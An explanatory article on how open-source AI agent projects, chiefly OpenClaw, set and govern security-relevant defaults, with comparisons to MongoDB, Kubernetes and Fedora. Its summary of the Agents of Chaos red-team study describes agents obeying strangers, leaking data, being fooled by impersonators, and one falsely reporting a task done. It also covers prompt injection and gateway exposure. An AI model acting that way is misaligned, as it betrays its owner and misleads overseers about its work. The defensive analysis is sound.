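# How open-source AI agent projects should govern security-relevant defaults and configuration changes

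## What is a security-relevant default, and which ones does an AI agent have?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task through actions such as running a command, editing a file, opening a web page or sending a message. After each action, the model reads the result and picks the next step. OpenClaw is an open-source agent, so anyone may read its code and propose changes. People install it on their own computer or server and talk to it in a browser or through chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. A background process called the Gateway receives their messages and passes them to the agent.

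AI agents have many settings, and few owners review them all. A default is the value a setting takes when the user has not chosen one. Some defaults, such as the colour theme, are harmless. A default is security-relevant if it affects who can reach the software, what the software may do, or what stops it. These defaults are important in an agent because the model acts on text that strangers may have written. A web page or e-mail can contain instructions aimed at the model (an attack called prompt injection), and the defaults limit the damage if the model follows them.

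A change to a default is capability-expanding if it lets an agent do more, or act with fewer checks, without the user having chosen this. It is restricting if the agent can do less, or must pass more checks, unless the user opts out. For example, approval prompts require the user's permission before the agent takes a particular action, so a release that turns them off is capability-expanding even if the agent's list of tools stays the same.

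### Who an upgrade affects

Projects set defaults in two ways. A new-install default is a value the setup program writes into the configuration at first setup. A fallback default is a value the software uses at run time when a setting is blank.

OpenClaw's `tools.profile`, which selects the agent's basic set of tools, has two defaults: the value setup writes and the behavior when the setting is blank. In September 2026, setup wrote the profile `coding` into new local configurations and left existing choices unchanged, according to OpenClaw's *tool policy*. If the setting is blank, perhaps because the owner wrote the file by hand, the agent gets the core tools with no filter, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, which gives it wider access than `coding` does.

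Suppose the maintainers (the people with authority to accept changes into a project or to release it) decide that agents should start with fewer tools. If they change the value that setup writes, only new installations get the narrower set. If they change what a blank value means, every installation with a blank there changes at its next upgrade, even though nobody opened the configuration file. Neither change affects owners who entered their own value.

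A restriction that applies only to new installs does nothing for machines already exposed. Expanding capabilities through a fallback default gives agents new powers even if their owners did nothing except upgrade. Installs on the same version can also have different settings, depending on when they were set up. For a time, OpenClaw's setup wrote the `messaging` profile, which is much narrower than `coding`, following the change *feat(onboarding)!: default tools profile to messaging*. Anyone who installed during that period and never changed the setting may still have `messaging`, while a new user on the same version has `coding`.

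Either edit can be a single line of code. In an open-source project, a contributor usually submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that others can read and comment on. Automated tests run, maintainers review the change, and one of them merges it into the main copy of the code. Most users receive it only when the maintainers publish a release, a numbered version that users install themselves or get through an updater.

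If the old behaviour amounts to a vulnerability, the project can publish a security advisory that describes the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. The vulnerability may also get a CVE, a uniquely numbered entry in a public catalogue that administrators and scanning tools can refer to. Advisories use version numbers to distinguish vulnerable machines from fixed ones. This works better for fallback defaults than for new-install defaults, because an upgrade replaces a fallback value but leaves a value written to the configuration file at setup unchanged.

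### What an agent's defaults govern

An agent's security-relevant defaults fall into six groups: network exposure and authentication, available tools, sandboxing, approval prompts, plugin installation, and access to the configuration itself.

OpenClaw's network defaults are strict. The quick-start option described in OpenClaw's *Onboarding (CLI)* sets the Gateway to accept connections only from the same machine and to require an automatically generated token even for those. It does not expose the Gateway through Tailscale, a service that joins a person's devices into a private network. For Telegram and WhatsApp, quick start allows direct messages only from senders on an allowlist. An owner who opens the Gateway to other machines must still use authentication, according to OpenClaw's setup reference.

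Tool defaults determine what the agent can attempt, and plugin defaults determine whose code it can use. If the owner picks a chat channel that comes as a plugin, setup prompts the owner for confirmation before installing it. The `coding` and `messaging` profiles also allow tools from any server the owner has configured through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Optional plugin tools need a further step. Explicitly setting the profile to `full` selects them, but leaving it blank does not.

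Sandbox defaults determine whether the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks it can access. Approval defaults determine when the agent asks a person for approval.

Access to the configuration belongs in its own group because an agent that can rewrite its settings while running can loosen all the other defaults. OpenClaw's limited profiles allow the agent maintenance actions such as restarting and updating, but don't let it even read the configuration. The `full` profile and a blank profile both let it read the configuration. Separately, the people who control the agent need administrator rights to grant the `full` permission mode, according to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*.

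| What the default governs | OpenClaw setting | Value if the owner chooses nothing | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network exposure | `gateway.bind` | Same machine only | New-install |
| Authentication | `gateway.auth` | Token | New-install |
| Available tools | `tools.profile` | `coding` from setup; no core filter if blank | Both |
| Sandboxing | `agents.defaults.sandbox.mode` | Off | Fallback |
| Commands on the host | `security` | `full` (any command) | Fallback |
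| Approval prompts | `ask` | Off | Fallback |
| A prompt nobody can answer | `askFallback` | `deny` | Fallback |

The defaults in the table are strict toward strangers and lenient toward the agent. This follows from the project's trust model, its written statement of whom the software trusts and which boundaries it guarantees. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* treats anyone who has authenticated to the Gateway as a trusted operator, and describes approvals as a way to reduce accidents, without guaranteeing that they separate one user from another. This makes sense for a single owner giving their own instructions. It is riskier once the agent reads a stranger's web page, because a model that follows an instruction injected there acts with the owner's authority.

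### One request, layer by layer

An owner might tell the agent, "delete the log files older than a month." The logs are in a folder inside the agent's workspace, the directory on the owner's machine where the agent keeps its files. The model generates the command `find logs -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete`, which would find and delete log files last modified more than thirty days ago. Several settings affect whether the files are deleted.

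**Tool profile.** The model needs a tool called `exec` to run any shell command. The `coding` profile, the `full` profile and a blank profile all include it. Under `messaging` or `minimal`, the agent has neither `exec` nor the tools for writing files, so the request fails here. This layer checks only the names of tools. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* warns that denying `write`, `edit` and `apply_patch` does not make shell commands read-only if `exec` remains allowed. An owner who denied those three tools to make the agent harmless would still lose the logs, because the agent could delete them through `exec`.

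**Sandbox mode** has three values. With `off`, commands run directly on the host, which is the owner's machine. With `non-main`, the owner's main conversation runs on the host, while group chats and other channel sessions run in a sandbox. With `all`, every session runs in a sandbox. Sandboxing is off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* from May 2026, and the documentation shipped with version 2026.6.9 has the same wording.

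If the owner has turned on the sandbox, what happens to the logs depends on the `workspaceAccess` setting. The default, `none`, gives the agent a separate workspace, so there are no logs for the command to delete. With `ro`, the sandbox contains a read-only view of the real workspace, so the deletion fails. With `rw`, the agent can write to the real folder, so a deletion inside the sandbox removes the real files. By default, OpenClaw uses Docker, the standard container software, and a Docker sandbox has no network connection unless the owner adds one. An authorised sender can still use the `/elevated` command to run things on the host, unless an operator role requires the sandbox.

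**Command policy and approval prompt.** With the sandbox off, the policy for host commands applies. Setting it to `deny` blocks every command, `allowlist` allows only programs on a list, and `full` allows any command. Another setting, `ask`, controls when the owner sees an approval prompt: never, when a command is not on the list, or every time. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* combines the two settings into five modes, which treat the deletion as follows.

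| Mode | Policy / prompt | What happens to the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| `deny` | deny / off | Blocked |
| `allowlist` | allowlist / off | Runs if the list covers it; otherwise refused silently |
| `ask` | allowlist / on a miss | Runs if the list covers it; otherwise the owner gets a prompt |
| `auto` | allowlist / on a miss | Runs if the list covers it; otherwise an automated reviewer allows it once, refuses with a reason, or asks the owner |
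| `full` | full / off | Runs at once |

A blank configuration has the settings in the last row, so on a fresh quick-start installation with the defaults unchanged, the agent deletes the logs on the real machine without prompting the owner.

In `ask` mode, an entry on the list that names only the program `find` covers any use of it, including deletions, unless the owner adds a pattern for the arguments. When someone clicks "always allow", OpenClaw creates a much narrower entry, which covers only the same command with the same arguments in the same directory. If OpenClaw needs to show a prompt but can't reach a screen, it refuses the command by default.

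Strict inline evaluation, which is also off by default, requires review for commands that contain other code or commands. It generally applies even in `full` mode, though some sessions with full permission skip it. OpenClaw's examples include `find -exec`, which passes each file to another program such as `rm`, but not `find -delete`, which would remove the same files. Because the check depends on how the model wrote the command, owners should not rely on it to prevent deletion.

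An owner can set command policy both in OpenClaw's configuration and in an approvals record kept on the machine that executes the commands. The stricter of the two normally applies, so it is hard to tell what the agent may do from any single line of the configuration. The command `openclaw exec-policy show` reports the policy in force, and `openclaw sandbox explain` does the same for sandboxing.

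### How other agents set their defaults

Other agents start from quite different positions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. The three researchers, at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked from official documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and public incident reports. They distinguish four stances a system can take before the user configures anything:

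- Open: the agent may do everything until the user locks it down. Aider, a coding agent for the terminal, comes with no sandbox.
- Closed: the agent may do little until the user allows more. OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox with the network off.
- Partial: common actions go ahead and dangerous ones need approval, as in Anthropic's Claude Code.
- Tiered: the stance differs from layer to layer. In Amazon's Bedrock, existing access permissions carry over, but safety guardrails apply only where the customer attaches them.

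Wang and colleagues also put OpenClaw in the tiered group, saying that it denies by default at the agent layer and allows tools inside the sandbox. That does not match OpenClaw's November 2026 documentation, where host commands default to `full` if the setting is left blank. They also classify GitHub's Copilot CLI as both open, for its "YOLO" mode, and closed, because it asks which directories to trust. A permissive mode that a user must switch on is not a default in the sense used here, so Aider is a clearer example of an open default.

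The paper's adoption counts are firmer. Of the 21 systems, 16 let users configure scope (which tools, files and networks the agent can reach), 15 have run-time approval, and 14 let users write policies. None puts trust labels on data or automatically checks each action against the user's original request, though both approaches are popular in academic work. But a system counts as an adopter if it ships at least one mechanism of a given type, whatever the default. OpenClaw, for example, counts as having run-time approval, although its approval prompts are off when the setting is blank.

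The claim that open defaults are "the source of every public incident in our corpus" is more doubtful. The paper's main example is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues attribute the same incident to an over-broad sandbox configuration, and later to permissions that had widened step by step. These are different causes, and the default is at fault only in the first explanation. The link between incidents and defaults is their interpretation, which they did not test.

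Wang and colleagues give approval fatigue as the main reason to hesitate before turning every prompt on. A request such as "refactor the authentication module" can set off dozens of prompts in Claude Code, one for each file write, shell command or external call, and people who must answer that many stop reading them. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper's evidence for it is weak. The paper includes no user study, and it cites a qualitative study of professional security analysts and their alarms for the statement that people click through more than 90% of browser security warnings.

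The usual remedies have drawbacks. An "always allow" button cuts the number of prompts, but each click widens what the agent may do, and users rarely take permissions back. Sandboxing lets a system skip prompts for anything that stays inside the boundary. Anthropic reports 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code this way, though the benefit depends on drawing the boundary correctly. Wang and colleagues prefer estimating the risk of each action and interrupting only for the risky ones. RTBAS, a research prototype that does this, stopped all targeted attacks in its tests while losing 2% of usefulness, but in April 2026 Wang and colleagues found no production system doing the same. OpenClaw's `auto` mode has since come close, with a reviewer that can approve low- and medium-risk commands on its own. OpenClaw suggests this mode for coding agents, but an owner has to select it.

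## How much do defaults decide how exposed users are?

OpenClaw's automated reviewer protects only the owners who select it, so its value depends on how many owners change their settings. The case for close governance of defaults assumes that few do. The best-known evidence is a wave of attacks on databases in 2017, which researchers linked to default settings.

### Databases left open to the internet

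Tens of thousands of organisations use the database program MongoDB. In late December 2016 the security researcher Victor Gevers found a ransom note in a MongoDB database that had no password, according to ITPro's *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit by ransomware* (2017). There were about 200 known victims on 3 January and more than 40,000 later that month, as Mathews reported in *MongoDB ransom attacks continue to plague administrators*, and the attackers had moved on to two other databases, Elasticsearch and CouchDB. Krebs on Security (2017) reported that almost nobody who paid got their data back, because rival attackers kept replacing one another's ransom notes.

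The attack needs little skill. Attackers scan the internet for machines that answer on MongoDB's usual port, connect without a password, delete the data and leave a note, according to eSecurity Planet's *MongoDB Ransomware Is Still Actively Hitting Exposed Databases*. Gevers and a fellow researcher, Niall Merrigan, warned that the victims were old MongoDB installations running a default configuration on cloud hosts, mostly Amazon's, according to Sophos' *Thousands of MongoDB databases compromised and held to ransom* (2017). Gevers had been contacting the owners of open databases, so the warning is well informed, but it covers only the victims. It doesn't show how many other owners kept the same defaults and came to no harm, for instance because a firewall protected the server.

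In September 2017, after a new wave of attacks had hit 26,000 servers, MongoDB told ITPro that its RPM and deb packages, two common formats for installing software on Linux, already refused network connections unless an administrator allowed them. The packages set this restriction in the configuration file they installed, so it worked like a new-install default. Development version 3.5.7 built the same restriction into the server program, and version 3.6 was about to make it a fallback default for everyone, however they had installed MongoDB. Someone who had set up a server years earlier, or from a plain archive, could have missed the packaged setting, which fits the researchers' remark that the victims were old installations.

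The published numbers don't show whether the new default reduced exposure, because they count victims, and victim counts depend heavily on what attackers are doing. The number of open databases surely did not grow two-hundredfold in January 2017, as the number of victims did. By the September wave, the researchers' running total of compromised databases had reached almost 76,000, according to Security Affairs' *MongoDB improves security amid new wave of ransom-attacks*. Gevers noticed then that attackers were missing new servers that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, had not yet listed. So a fall in victims after version 3.6 could have come from the safer default, from attackers losing interest, or from a change in what Shodan listed.

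The attacks continued. eSecurity Planet and Flare's *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* both describe later campaigns against unsecured default configurations, and eSecurity Planet also mentions configurations copied from elsewhere. A better test would compare servers of the same age on the same hosts, some installed from a package that already accepted only local connections by default and others from an archive that did not. MongoDB's staggered change made that comparison possible, but the 2017 totals combine all the servers.

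Other databases made similar changes. Redis added a "protected mode" in version 3.2 in 2016. If the owner has set neither a password nor a network address, the server answers only local connections and sends all others an error that explains why. The mode applies whenever those settings are missing, so it also covers old installations after an upgrade. Elasticsearch turned on authentication by default in version 8.0 in 2022, five years after the ransom attacks reached it. Counting exposed servers before and after these releases would not isolate their effect either, because the number of installations and the firewalls of cloud providers were also changing.

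### Counting OpenClaw from the outside

Internet scanners send requests to public addresses and store the replies. To find a particular program, researchers search the replies for something distinctive, such as the title of its web page or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) of its browser tab icon. Different searches give different totals, and in early 2026 the highest total for OpenClaw was more than twenty times the lowest.

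Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", which use the program's earlier names, so it missed pages that already had the new one. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype*, published in February, first searched by page title, which found 24,034 instances, and then by icon, which found 40,214. The company wrote that it had watched exposure grow in real time over 24 hours, but much of the increase may be due to the change of method. Only 23,505 of the 40,214 instances showed an active control panel, which is close to the original title count. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* adds that the 40,214 instances shared 28,663 internet addresses, so a count of addresses would have been almost a third lower.

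Later counts were larger. In *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, Constantinescu (2026) noted that the new total was a sharp jump from others reported the same day. Claw Times reports that in late March, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a live Censys search during an interview and got almost half a million results. But Censys data for 31 March confirmed only 63,070 live instances, according to *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026). Maor's search probably used looser criteria, which can return stale records and unrelated pages.

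| Date in 2026 | Reported by | Count | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Pages with either of two older titles |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 24,034 | Pages with a matching title |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Instances with a matching icon |
| 12 February | Constantinescu | Over 135,000 | Internet-facing instances |
| Late March | Claw Times | Almost 500,000 | Results of a live search |
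| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Hosts that answered a probe |

CyberDesserts interprets the last figure as a sharp fall from a February peak. The figure is less than half of the 135,000 but higher than SecurityScorecard's 40,214, and only repeated scans with one method could show the trend. SecurityScorecard's breakdown by hosting company also deserves little weight, because its entries add up to 7,122 addresses while the stated total is 4,574.

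An exposed instance is one whose login page a stranger can reach. Censys found that most of the instances it saw still required a token. SecurityScorecard described the panels as having "full system access", which an attacker would gain only after getting in. It also judged that most instances ran vulnerable versions, because 78% of the page titles dated from before 29 January, when version 2026.1.29 fixed three serious flaws. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many instances were broken into.

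A local-only Gateway doesn't guarantee safety either. One of those three flaws, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker steal the owner's token through a malicious link even if the Gateway accepted only local connections. A proxy can also undo the protection. According to ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities*, an unofficial page, the Gateway used to approve connections from its own machine automatically. If an owner put a web server such as Nginx in front of it to pass on outside traffic, every visitor appeared to be local. ClawDocs credits the software company JFrog with finding an authentication bypass in 93.4% of reachable instances. This is hard to reconcile with Censys's observation about tokens, and the percentage is weak evidence without details of JFrog's sampling method.

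### Did OpenClaw accept outside connections by default?

SecurityScorecard blamed the exposure on a default, writing that "out of the box" OpenClaw listens on `0.0.0.0`, meaning all of the machine's network interfaces. It said OpenClaw should instead listen on `127.0.0.1`, the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. Techzine and ClawDocs repeated the claim. ClawDocs lists the "old default" under `gateway.host`, although the actual setting is `gateway.bind`. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* gives loopback as the default, tells users not to expose the interface to the public internet, and puts such exposure out of scope for vulnerability reports.

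The code supports both accounts, depending on how people install the program. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), a third-party review, checked the company's claims against version 2026.2.6-3. In an ordinary installation, the Gateway uses loopback if neither the command line nor the configuration names an address, and it will not start on any wider address without a token or password. In the Docker setup for OpenClaw 2026.3.2, however, the file that starts the containers sets the address to `lan` unless the user picks another. The setup script still did this in September 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage*.

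According to the documentation, the Gateway has to listen beyond the container's loopback address because a container has its own private network, and even a browser on the host couldn't reach the Gateway otherwise. That doesn't explain why the same file publishes port 18789 without naming a host address, which makes Docker accept connections on all of the host's interfaces. Publishing the port as `127.0.0.1:18789:18789` would have kept the panel on the owner's machine while leaving the Gateway's own setting at `lan`. The difference is small on a laptop behind a home router, but on a rented server with a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can reach the login page.

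So from version 2026.2.6-3, ordinary installations were local by default and the Docker setup was not. The default is less certain for the older Clawdbot and Moltbot builds, which made up most of the exposed pages. The third-party review did not examine those builds and says they may have been more permissive. On 31 January, when they were still the most common, Censys wrote that the program listened locally by default. GitLab carries an advisory for versions up to 2026.2.9 that says the same. Both sources make a local default likely for ordinary installations of the older builds, but neither is a check of the old code.

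Hosting companies add defaults of their own. E2B runs agents in cloud sandboxes, and the quick-start script in its *OpenClaw gateway* documentation starts the Gateway with `--bind lan` and turns off its device check. If the user supplies no token, the script uses `my-gateway-token`, which anyone can read in that documentation. Stricter defaults from OpenClaw's maintainers would not change these settings for users of the script.

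*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, attributes the exposed gateways to Docker misconfiguration, cloud deployment and deliberate choice. SecurityScorecard found that the gateways cluster at a few large hosting companies and suspects that people are reusing insecure templates. The scans can't separate these causes, because the page title and icon are the same whether the address came from the Docker file, a host's template or the owner. Defaults probably account for part of the exposure, but these scans can't establish whether that part is a tenth or most of it.

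### How many owners keep the defaults?

A scan of open instances is a poor measure of how often people keep a safe default, because it misses owners who kept the local-only setting. SecurityScorecard says "a significant portion" of the instances it found used default configurations, but gives no number. A proper measurement would need a sample of all installations, including those scanners can't reach, and a record of which settings their owners had changed.

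User reports give limited evidence of how much defaults matter. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted reports of OpenClaw security problems using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Access problems made up 35.3% of the weaknesses it identified, ahead of exposed data at 18.4% and injection at 16.7%. The access group includes permissive defaults, but also weak authentication and agents that exceeded their permissions. One user who had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram complained that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The figures cover only problems that people chose to report, so they do not show how common each problem is among users or how many a different default would have prevented.

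There are also signs that owners are slow to make changes. MongoDB owners were still losing data in September 2017, after months of headlines. Most exposed OpenClaw pages still had an old name when SecurityScorecard scanned them, though the latest name was then only days old. These examples concern upgrades and repairs, and someone who is slow to upgrade may still have chosen their settings carefully. But they are a reason to doubt advice that depends on every owner acting. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, warns that OpenClaw has limited built-in security controls and that users should be ready to add guardrails themselves, but the warning helps only those who read it.

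### The dispute over *Agents of Chaos*

If researchers change an agent's defaults before testing it, their results may describe a product that few people run. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, made this complaint about a widely reported paper from February 2026.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty AI researchers try to break a group of OpenClaw agents over two weeks. Each agent ran around the clock on its own cloud virtual machine and was connected to Discord. Most also had an e-mail account. Some agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and others used the open-weight Kimi K2.5. The team gave them unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, and placed no limits on their tools. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions, and people other than their owners could talk to them.

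The paper presents eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information and were fooled by people posing as their owners. In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a fictional password secret, and then to delete the e-mail containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting e-mail. After the researcher pressed it and twice approved a drastic alternative, the agent reset its local mail setup. It lost access to its mail and did not properly check that the secret was gone. The paper also describes attacks that failed, including an attempt to get an agent to send spoofed e-mail. Shapira and colleagues say they set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not try to estimate how often they do.

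In OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger objected that the team had run the program "in sudo mode with disabled guardrails", with broad shell access and no sandboxing, and then reported the results as if these were the default settings. Steinberger added that OpenClaw is built for one trusted person per agent.

The original paper called the permissions "project-specific choices" but did not say how they differed from OpenClaw's defaults, so a reader could easily miss that some were not standard. In a revised version, Shapira and colleagues state explicitly that the shell access and lack of tool restrictions were "in contrast to the default settings", and that the setup ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's channels. They call the result a "homebrewed" system for many agents and many users.

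Steinberger is right about the administrator rights and the strangers on Discord, but his point about sandboxing is weaker. OpenClaw ships with its sandbox off, even in the Docker setup of version 2026.3.2, so a test without it was closer to the shipped product than a sandboxed test would have been. The team was more careful than an ordinary user in one respect, because it ran the agents in a virtual machine, away from anyone's personal files. Shell access was also ordinary, since the default agent could already run programs in February, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026).

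The paper therefore shows what can happen when strangers can instruct an agent with wide powers, but not how much of the harm came from the changed settings, because the team never ran the same attacks against an unmodified installation. Some failures, such as an agent reporting that it had finished a task when it had not, might well have happened under stricter permissions too. Others depended on outsiders being able to message the agent.

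Security testers should therefore report the agent's version, the installation method and every setting that differs from the shipped default. The installation method matters because OpenClaw's Docker setup has a different network default. Where possible, testers should also run the same attacks against the shipped configuration.

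## How do mature open-source projects decide to change a default?

A single maintainer can change a default by merging a one-line edit. For large changes, Kubernetes, Fedora, Python and Chromium all require a written proposal and approval from particular people. They differ in which changes need a proposal and in whether anyone responsible for security has to agree.

### Kubernetes: a proposal and an outside reviewer

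Kubernetes runs programs packaged as containers across groups of machines called clusters. Its contributors work in special interest groups (SIGs), each responsible for part of the project. SIG Node, for example, maintains the kubelet, the program that starts containers on each machine.

In Kubernetes, someone proposing a significant change first looks for support in the relevant special interest group (SIG), then opens a tracking issue and writes a Kubernetes Enhancement Proposal (KEP). The KEP covers the reasons for the change, the design, the risks, the tests, and how to upgrade and downgrade. Its approvers must mark it `implementable` before the change can go into a release.

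The author also fills in a production readiness questionnaire, which covers whether administrators can turn the feature off again, how a rollout could fail, and which measurements would warn them. One question is whether enabling the feature changes any default behaviour. In its template, Kubernetes tells authors to be "extremely careful here", because such a change can surprise users or break their automation.

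A separate team reviews the answers. Kubernetes' *KEP-1194* (2019) introduced this review because a feature's own developers normally write and approve its KEP, so nobody reliably represented the people who run clusters. According to Kubernetes' *Production Readiness Review Process*, reviewers slightly outside the SIG noticed things it had missed in trial reviews. New approvers first shadow the team for at least one release and must show that they can push for changes when a proposal needs them.

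Since version 1.21, a KEP has needed this team's approval to join a release. The rule passed by lazy consensus, meaning silence counted as agreement. In Kubernetes' *Production readiness policy lazy consensus*, one developer wrote in January 2021 that they had missed the e-mail over the holidays and learned of the rule only because automated checks were already enforcing it.

The review leaves a record in the repository. For each KEP, the author adds a small file that names the readiness approver for each stage, and an automated check looks for the file. Years later, anyone can find out who was responsible for reviewing a feature when it became a default.

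The release calendar determines how soon a changed default can reach users. For version 1.38, Kubernetes started the cycle on 31 August 2026, required enhancement proposals (KEPs) to be ready for review by 22 September, and closed the list of enhancements on 29 September. It plans to release on 16 December, so even a KEP approved on the last day would take eleven weeks to reach users.

The release team enforces these dates. In June 2026, Chowdhury (2026), in *[URGENT] Final call for v1.37 Enhancements*, warned that the team would remove any KEP with an unfinished questionnaire or no named readiness approver, unless the author obtained an exception. Two days later, Swain (2026), in *[ANNOUNCEMENT] v1.37 PRR Freeze in Effect*, reported that 106 enhancements had opted in and that the team had removed seven after the deadline. The figures don't show how many of the seven had real safety problems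 and how many had missing paperwork.

### When a Kubernetes feature turns on

After approval, most new features sit behind a feature gate, a switch that moves through three stages. In alpha, the feature is off unless an administrator enables it. In beta, it is usually on, but administrators can turn it off. Once the feature is stable, the gate is normally locked on. Feature authors should expect to take nine months to a year to reach the stable stage, according to Kubernetes' *Enhancement Tracking and Backlog* (2026).

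Most Kubernetes features become enabled by default when they move from alpha to beta. Some used to reach beta incomplete. *KEP-5241* (2025) ended this by requiring a feature to meet all its functional, security, monitoring and testing requirements before its gate is on by default. The policy followed six months of discussion, according to Last Week In Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending May 11* (2025). The policy relies on the SIG's approvers to enforce the security requirement, with the readiness reviewers as a final check. It does not add a security specialist to the process.

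New beta APIs are an exception to the rule that beta features are on by default. An API is an interface through which programs give the cluster instructions. Kubernetes' documentation advised against using beta APIs in production, yet they were on by default, and a survey of cluster administrators found that over 90% left them on in production clusters. *KEP-3136* therefore turned new beta APIs off by default. The same survey found that over 30% had turned on alpha features in at least some production clusters, which suggests that administrators who want an unfinished feature will turn it on themselves.

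The survey is better evidence of how many people keep a default than anything available for OpenClaw. It does not distinguish administrators who wanted the beta APIs from those who never thought about them, but the second number shows that many administrators change settings when they have a reason.

deads2k (2022) opened the tracking issue, *Beta APIs Are Off by Default*, on 13 January 2022, and the proposal merged by the deadline of 3 February, in time for version 1.24. The decision was quick partly because beta APIs that were already on stayed on, as did their later versions. The maintainers left the change out of the release's public notice on deprecations and removals because it affected only future APIs.

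In October 2022, months after Kubernetes 1.24 shipped with the change, a bot closed the tracking issue as "not planned" because nobody had commented on it for a while. An auditor who relied on issue status would have concluded that the project had dropped the idea.

### The seccomp default that stayed off

A restriction is much harder to introduce in software that people already run. Programs open files, start other programs and use other operating system services through system calls. Seccomp is a Linux feature that filters these calls to limit what an attacker can do after taking over a program.

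Docker 1.10 began applying a default seccomp profile. Kubernetes 1.2 had no way to control the profile, so its developers turned it off to avoid breaking anything, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-135*. That made "unconfined" (no filter) the fallback default. The developers explicitly ruled out changing that default when they later moved seccomp to the stable stage. Kubernetes (2021) defended the choice for compatibility reasons, but added that it made programs more likely to run unfiltered and needed fixing in the long term.

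Kubernetes' *KEP-2413*, created on 3 February 2021, originally proposed to fix this by applying the container software's own profile to every workload that did not specify one. *KEP-2413* argued that this could help protect clusters against undiscovered vulnerabilities. The main risk was that some programs would fail because they needed a system call that the profile blocks.

The proposal was created six days before the deadline for version 1.21, missed it, and moved to 1.22. During code review, the developers decided to require a second switch. The feature gate would make the new default available, but it would take effect only on machines where an administrator had also set `seccompDefault`.

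Grunert added this design to the proposal in *Update SeccompDefault KEP upgrade strategy*, and the discussion there contains the best objections. A reviewer, mmdriley, liked the compromise but worried that it only postponed the compatibility problems, which would return when pressure grew to turn the feature on for everyone. The rollout plan also assumed that administrators had thorough tests for every application on their clusters, which was not the case in mmdriley's experience. A single incompatible application could hold up a whole cluster. The reviewer suggested that Kubernetes supply a filter that only logs forbidden calls, to show administrators what would break, and asked whether the setting could apply to individual workloads.

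Grunert offered to improve the documentation and was open to adding a per-workload choice later, but pointed out that this would require an API change. The approver agreed to defer it, and the opt-in design went ahead. The feature reached alpha in 1.22, beta in 1.25 and stable in 1.27, about two years after the proposal.

At that point its feature gate was locked on, but Kubernetes still applied no seccomp profile unless the administrator asked for one. A maintainer retitled the Kubernetes tracking issue *Kubelet option to enable seccomp by default* to make clear that the default had not changed. When Akihiro Suda asked there whether anyone was discussing changing the default, the answer was "unfortunately not", because the change could break existing workloads on upgrade. Tenable's *4.2.14 Ensure that the --seccomp-default parameter is set to true* therefore tells administrators to turn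 the protection on themselves.

The procedure caught a real danger and kept a clear record of the objections and replies. But the people who could block the change were mostly thinking about what it might break, and nobody had equal power to insist that leaving the filter off was also a risk. When asked about SIG Security's part in the proposal, a contributor replied in the tracking issue that the group only needed to know the proposal existed. That fits Kubernetes' *SIG Security Charter*, which lets the group campaign for better defaults but gives it no component code and leaves the final decision on fixing a problem to the SIG responsible for the code.

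Reviewers who concentrate on breakage will tend to be stricter about changes that restrict what software can do than about changes that expand it, because giving software more freedom rarely breaks anything that already works.

### Fedora: defaults as a category

Fedora is a Linux distribution, an operating system assembled from thousands of separate projects, with a new release about every six months. Its change procedure distinguishes self-contained changes, which affect a few packages, from system-wide changes, which explicitly include changes to system-wide defaults.

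In Fedora, the owner of a change writes a public page that describes it, its benefits, its effect on upgrades and how to test it. The page must also include a contingency plan: how to undo the change if it isn't ready, the deadline for doing so, and whether the unfinished work should delay the release. A coordinator announces the proposal to the community. After at least a week of public comment, the Fedora Engineering Steering Committee, whose nine members are elected by contributors, votes on it in a public ticket. Proposals for system-wide changes are due months before the release, which leaves time to use the contingency plan.

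Fedora's cryptographic settings show how a project can change defaults over several releases. Many programs on a Fedora system follow one shared policy on which encryption methods and signatures to accept, so tightening it can cut many programs off from old servers at once. Fedora 33, released in October 2020, stopped accepting the outdated TLS 1.0 and 1.1 protocols by default.

The next step, ending trust in SHA-1 signatures, was harder. SHA-1 is an old method of computing a file's fingerprint, and researchers have shown that two different files can be given the same one, which makes signatures based on it unsafe. In 2022 Alexander Sosedkin, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, proposed the change for Fedora. He expected a lot to break, so the plan covered three releases, with warnings and trial periods before the change took effect in Fedora 39. The change was delayed, and OpenSSL, the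 most widely used of the affected libraries, did not stop trusting SHA-1 signatures by default until Fedora 41, in October 2024.

Compatibility concerns slowed this restriction, as they had with seccomp, but Fedora eventually changed the default. Its plan named a release in which the restriction would take effect for everyone, whereas the Kubernetes developers had settled on an opt-in setting with no date for going further. A target date can keep a change under consideration even if the date slips by a year.

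### Python: a security fix in a maintenance release

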